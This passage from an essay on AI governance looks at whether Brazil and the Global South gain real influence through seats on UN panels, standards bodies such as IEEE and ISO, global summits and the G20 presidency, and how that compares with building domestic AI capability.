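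World Bank researchers count Brazil among the developing countries that use generative AI most, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists it with China, India and the Philippines as comparatively well prepared, as Fundação Ulysses Guimarães notes. The foundation also warns that automation tends to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

National use is high but unequal. Montagner's *AI for Good*, a slide presentation from the labour ministry, reports that women use generative AI less than men at work, for study and in their free time, and that Black women are more excluded than white women. In 2024 Cetic.br, the centre that surveys internet use in Brazil, scored people on nine indicators, including connection cost, connection speed and the devices they own. Only 22 per cent of Brazilians aged ten or over reached the top band, and hardly anyone in the poorest classes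 did. Someone with a prepaid phone and little data may count as an internet user but be unable to take an online course or contest an automated decision.

Using AI also doesn't give a country the ability to build it. Brazil has research centres and a large software industry, but the leading general-purpose models come from companies in the United States and China, and a Brazilian business that relies on one can lose access or face a higher price without any say. The PBIA is meant to reduce this dependence, for example with R$1 billion for a "sovereign cloud", computing capacity under Brazilian control for government data. That would give the state more control over where its data is stored but would not produce a competitive model.

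The capacity to regulate may be the weakest of the three. Experienced jurists drafted a law for Brazil in 2022, but four years later the Chamber had still not voted on it. Enforcing such a law will require officials who can read an impact assessment and tell when a company has left something out. The PBIA sets aside R$8 million for training public servants in AI.

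## Does a seat on these bodies give Brazil and the Global South influence?

Prestes doesn't seem to have said in public who is missing when experts write AI standards. His closest remark, that UNESCO's Recommendation could break the "power asymmetry" in AI, is about the technology as a whole and not the membership of committees. A workshop in Brussels on 14 July 2025 was about what AI governance could learn from the "Global Majority", a newer name for roughly the same countries as the Global South. United Nations University's *Learning from the Global Majority* lists the workshop's nine guest speakers and five co-hosts but doesn't mention Prestes. His absence from the list is weak evidence of his views, since the event was small and he may not have been there.

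Two other Brazilians did take part. One was Thiago Moraes of Brazil's data protection authority. The other, José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira of the think tank LAPIN, spoke about Indigenous territories, mainly in the Amazon. The satellite service Starlink has recently brought fast internet to these territories, and residents use it to reach doctors and schools and to track invasions of their land. This would count as a success in internet access statistics, but it also makes residents depend on a single provider. Laranjeira complained that Brazil's digital strategies expand infrastructure without properly consulting the people who live there.

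### Who takes part

Latin America does not appear to be short of seats on the UN's expert bodies. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024, had 39 members. Four of them, or about 10 per cent, came from Latin America and the Caribbean: one each from Brazil (Estela Aranha, a government adviser), Argentina, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago. The region had the same share of seats on the UN digital cooperation panel, and it has about 8 per cent of the world's people. On the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the General Assembly's rules allow at most two of the 40 members to share a nationality, so the limit is the same for Brazil as for the United States.

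Good numbers on influence over technical standards are scarce. *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (Globethics, 2026) reports that ILIA 2025, a Latin American index of AI development, found that the region's thin representation in the main standards bodies reduces its influence over global rules.

### What it costs to take part

IEEE 7007 took more than four years of mostly unpaid work. A large technology company can pay an engineer to do this work, but a professor has to fit it around teaching and find a grant for the flights, and a neighbourhood association in Belém has nobody to send. Someone who drops out for six months may return to find the others have settled the wording.

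Joining an IEEE working group is free, but anyone who wants to vote on the finished draft must pay for membership of the IEEE's standards arm or for that single ballot. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through national standards bodies. Each country on a committee has one vote, so Brazil can formally match the United States. But much depends on who wrote the draft, and a country that sends one person to a meeting can't follow several drafting groups at once.

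Globethics, an ethics network that gathered the views of Latin American organisations, adds that almost all the documents are in English. This matters more in standards work than in most meetings, because a single word can determine whether a clause is a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"), and people can spend hours arguing over which to use.

UN consultations are cheaper to join but give each person very little time. Data Privacy Brazil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that one online consultation before the UN's 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance had more than 600 registered participants and another had about 300, with three minutes for each speaker. Hearing from 600 people would have taken thirty hours. At the consultation on 12 May, many people who had registered to speak never appeared on the speakers' list, and the organisers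 had published no criteria for choosing speakers.

Data Privacy Brazil, a research and advocacy organisation, also found that some groups hesitated to publish criticism because they feared visa problems. This barrier is easy to miss because groups that keep quiet still count as participants.

### Do more seats bring neglected problems into view?

The simplest argument for inclusion is that people notice the problems they have lived with. Png (2022) writes that perspectives from the Global South put the sidelined priorities and concerns of most of the world's people at the centre. At a roundtable of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that writes telecoms standards, participants said that standards can be tools for inclusion if the Global South helps develop them (ITU, *AI Standards for Global Impact*).

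People from Latin America can raise problems that an engineer in California could find out about but has less reason to look for. For example, the Latin American groups that Globethics consulted raised concerns about the working conditions of people in the region who label data and screen violent content for AI companies, often without labour protection or psychological support. They also raised concerns about data centres using water in places that are already short of it.

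Nationality is a poor guide to what someone has lived through. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, points out that many of the harms it expects AI to cause in the Global South come from unequal power and are not unique to any region. A well-off economist from São Paulo may know less about an unfair benefits system than a claimant in Rotterdam does. Prestes is unusual in having both Brazilian nationality and relevant experience, from his childhood in Belém. Even so, the UN panel he sat on omitted the urban poor from its examples of marginalised groups it wanted to hear from. A member with the right experience can raise a problem, but the panel's nineteen other members still have to find it important.

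### Being in the room and setting the agenda

Data Privacy Brazil accepts that the Global South is increasingly present at international meetings, but criticises what happens there. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of government summits on AI and the first in the Global South, raised high hopes. According to Data Privacy Brazil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, the programme leaned towards industrial policy, the big technology companies got the prominent platform, and the final declaration contained principles but no concrete commitments. Local organisations had a limited place in the official programme, which one civil society leader compared to being invited into the living room for the photograph while others make the decisions in the kitchen. Data Privacy Brazil doesn't want its members to fill a "Global South quota".

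TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, reached a similar view after the 2025 summit in Paris and the later one in New Delhi. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis writes for the group that both summits excluded civil society from the negotiations and that participation from the Global South remains largely symbolic. She reports proposals to hold regional meetings before each global one, give them real power over its agenda, and hear testimony from affected communities in their own languages.

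Data Privacy Brazil's most practical proposal is for organisers to record who contributed what, which ideas they accepted or rejected, and why. It comes from NETmundial+10, a 2024 meeting on internet governance. Such a record would not force anyone to accept an idea, but it would let people check whether a seat had any effect. On the UN digital cooperation panel, it would have shown who talked Prestes out of his declaration of digital rights, and with what arguments.

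The New Delhi example also complicates this position. India, a Global South country, had as much power over the summit's agenda as any host can have, and used it to promote investment and innovation. Brazil's President Lula, a guest, was one of the few leaders who called for more serious discussion of global governance. So the Global South did set an agenda in New Delhi, but not the one that Data Privacy Brazil and TEDIC wanted. Their quarrel is partly with governments, including those of the Global South, so shifting power from the United States or the European Union to India doesn't settle it.

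### Is capability worth more than a seat?

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) doubt that seats are the right thing to ask for. They argue that inclusion depends on whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and get computing power. Even if its officials sit on these bodies, a ministry that can't test a model has to rely on the supplier's assurance that it is safe.

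They also write that countries of the Global South are heard most in places like the UN General Assembly, where resolutions carry legitimacy but are not binding. These countries have the least influence where decisions have more force, such as in export controls, bilateral technology deals, and the standards work of ISO, the IEEE and the ITU.

Standards fit this pattern less well than export controls because most are voluntary. They gain force when a law refers to them or a customer insists on them. Minh Tran Vu Ha, one of the speakers in Brussels, described helping Vietnam's largest technology company adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. No treaty required this, but a firm that wants foreign clients may find it hard to refuse.

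Africa and Latin America have far fewer AI resources than the United States. Cai and Guan put private investment in AI in 2025 at $344.7 billion worldwide, of which the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83 per cent. They count about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. Latin America attracts 1.12 per cent of the world's AI investment, according to an index that Globethics cites. *Regulação Global da Inteligência Artificial* (Schwether and Pagliari, 2025), by two Brazilian scholars of international relations, concludes that technologically advanced countries shape the norms.

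Prestes's career gives this position some support. He became chair of IEEE 7007 after years of work on an earlier robotics standard, so he was already skilled when he took the role.

Cai and Guan's argument warrants some caution because they praise China's proposals for global AI governance, and China is a major supplier of the cloud services and open models that a country would use to build capability. They acknowledge the risk of depending on China and recommend contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier. But any country that sells computing power would benefit if poorer countries asked for it instead of votes.

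The better objection is that building laboratories and training regulators takes many years, and other people are writing the rules now. Governments also bargain for capability, and they need to be present to do it. The July 2024 UN resolution on building AI capacity, which China promoted, came from the General Assembly, the body where Cai and Guan find the least binding force.

How much the argument matters depends on the country. For Fiji, a seat without staff to support it may be close to worthless. Brazil has universities, jurists and engineers who could do this work, and Cai and Guan themselves place it with India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the countries that seek technological and regulatory autonomy. But Brazil lacks people whose job is to follow a draft standard for four years. That is also a capacity gap, though a few salaries and air fares cost far less than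 a data centre.

CADE's *Brazil emphasises role of standards in shaping AI policy and economic strategy* describes a meeting at Brazil's science ministry where officials discussed how the country could gain a larger role in shaping AI standards. Pedro Ivo, a secretary at the industry ministry, told the meeting that standards can lower costs and make trade easier. This commercial argument would probably do more to persuade a finance ministry to provide money than an appeal to fairness.

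### One expert, or a government with the chair

An expert who serves in a personal capacity gives a country a voice without much effort from its government. Prestes, who held such a seat on the UN panel, could propose a new declaration of rights without asking Brazil's foreign ministry. But no government backed him when others objected, and the panel settled for something weaker.

Brazil tried a more expensive route to influence in 2024, when it held the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The diplomat Marcelo Martinez described the work involved at a July 2025 session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025). For the working group on the digital economy alone, Brazil started about a year ahead and involved more than 50 people from more than 15 organisations, who held 13 coordination meetings. The work produced seven events and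 11 documents. Only one of the documents came from the G20 itself, a sign of how hard it is to get the whole group to agree. Martinez said the exercise pushes a developing country to the limits of its staff and money, and that Brazil could not have done it without the ITU, UNESCO and the OECD.

In return, Brazil could choose the subjects. It put information integrity, roughly the fight against disinformation online, before the G20 for the first time, although its diplomats worried that other members would refuse to discuss it. Martinez thinks this helped to get the subject into the UN's Global Digital Compact. He also admitted that the OECD and the UN's communications department were already promoting it, and joked that a diplomat has to do some propaganda for his country. Brazil seems to have helped advance an idea that already had powerful supporters.

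Prestes had a small part in the discussions around the presidency. The Datasphere Initiative's agenda for a meeting on Brazil's G20 digital priorities lists him as moderator of the AI panel. The meeting brought together officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Eliana Emediato of the science ministry was to present AI as one of the working group's priorities. Six speakers would then respond, including people from the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, the Brazilian AI industry association and Fairwork, a research project on working conditions. The panel had forty minutes, about five for each speaker. The government had chosen AI as a priority by then, and the moderator's job was to run the discussion. According to ELLIIT, Prestes has also been a member of a World Economic Forum working group on the G20's digital agenda, but it is unclear what he did there.

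The G20 presidency gives a country more influence than an expert's seat does, but only for a year. South Africa took over in 2025 and kept information integrity on the programme, but a less sympathetic successor might have dropped it. The G20 also leaves out most of the world's countries, and Martinez called Brazil's presidency a contradiction because Brazil believes in forums where every state has a place.

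The two ways of working can help each other. Laranjeira, who spoke in Brussels about the Amazon, had been a UNESCO consultant to Brazil's presidency on information integrity and AI. An expert who gives a government ideas during its presidency may achieve more than one who sits on a panel of twenty, though with less public credit.

### What Latin America asked for in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Globethics had prepared a joint position for it with 30 civil society organisations and academic institutions from ten countries and wider networks. The participants answered a survey, met online on 19 June and met in person on 24 June at a ministerial summit on AI ethics for Latin America and the Caribbean.

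Their requests drew on all three arguments. They asked for public money to keep people from the region in ISO, ITU and IEEE working groups, and for language support. They wanted civil society participation to be a binding condition of AI governance, with protection against reprisals and the power to request audits when risks are serious. They also asked for shared computing infrastructure and independent capacity to audit AI systems. A separate fund, with money from the companies that build the most advanced models, would pay for digital text collections in Indigenous and creole languages.

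The groups also called for binding international agreements, bans on systems incompatible with human rights, and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. TEDIC, which had made its own submissions, wanted platforms to report how well their automated moderation works in each language. It noted that language models barely exist for more than 400 Indigenous languages of Latin America.

The Dialogue could grant none of this directly. The General Assembly designed it for discussion, and it ends with a summary by the co-chairs rather than a text that governments negotiate and adopt. The summary can record a request for a language fund, but someone else has to pay for it, and the UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs. It is unclear how many of the region's requests have moved forward since July.

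In Global Network Initiative's *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes*, a Latin American speaker describes joining a panel in the main programme on the opportunities and implications of AI, in a session with heads of state and ministers. The speaker valued the chance but thought that too little connects one such meeting to the next, and wanted lasting regional forums that feed into the global process. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.
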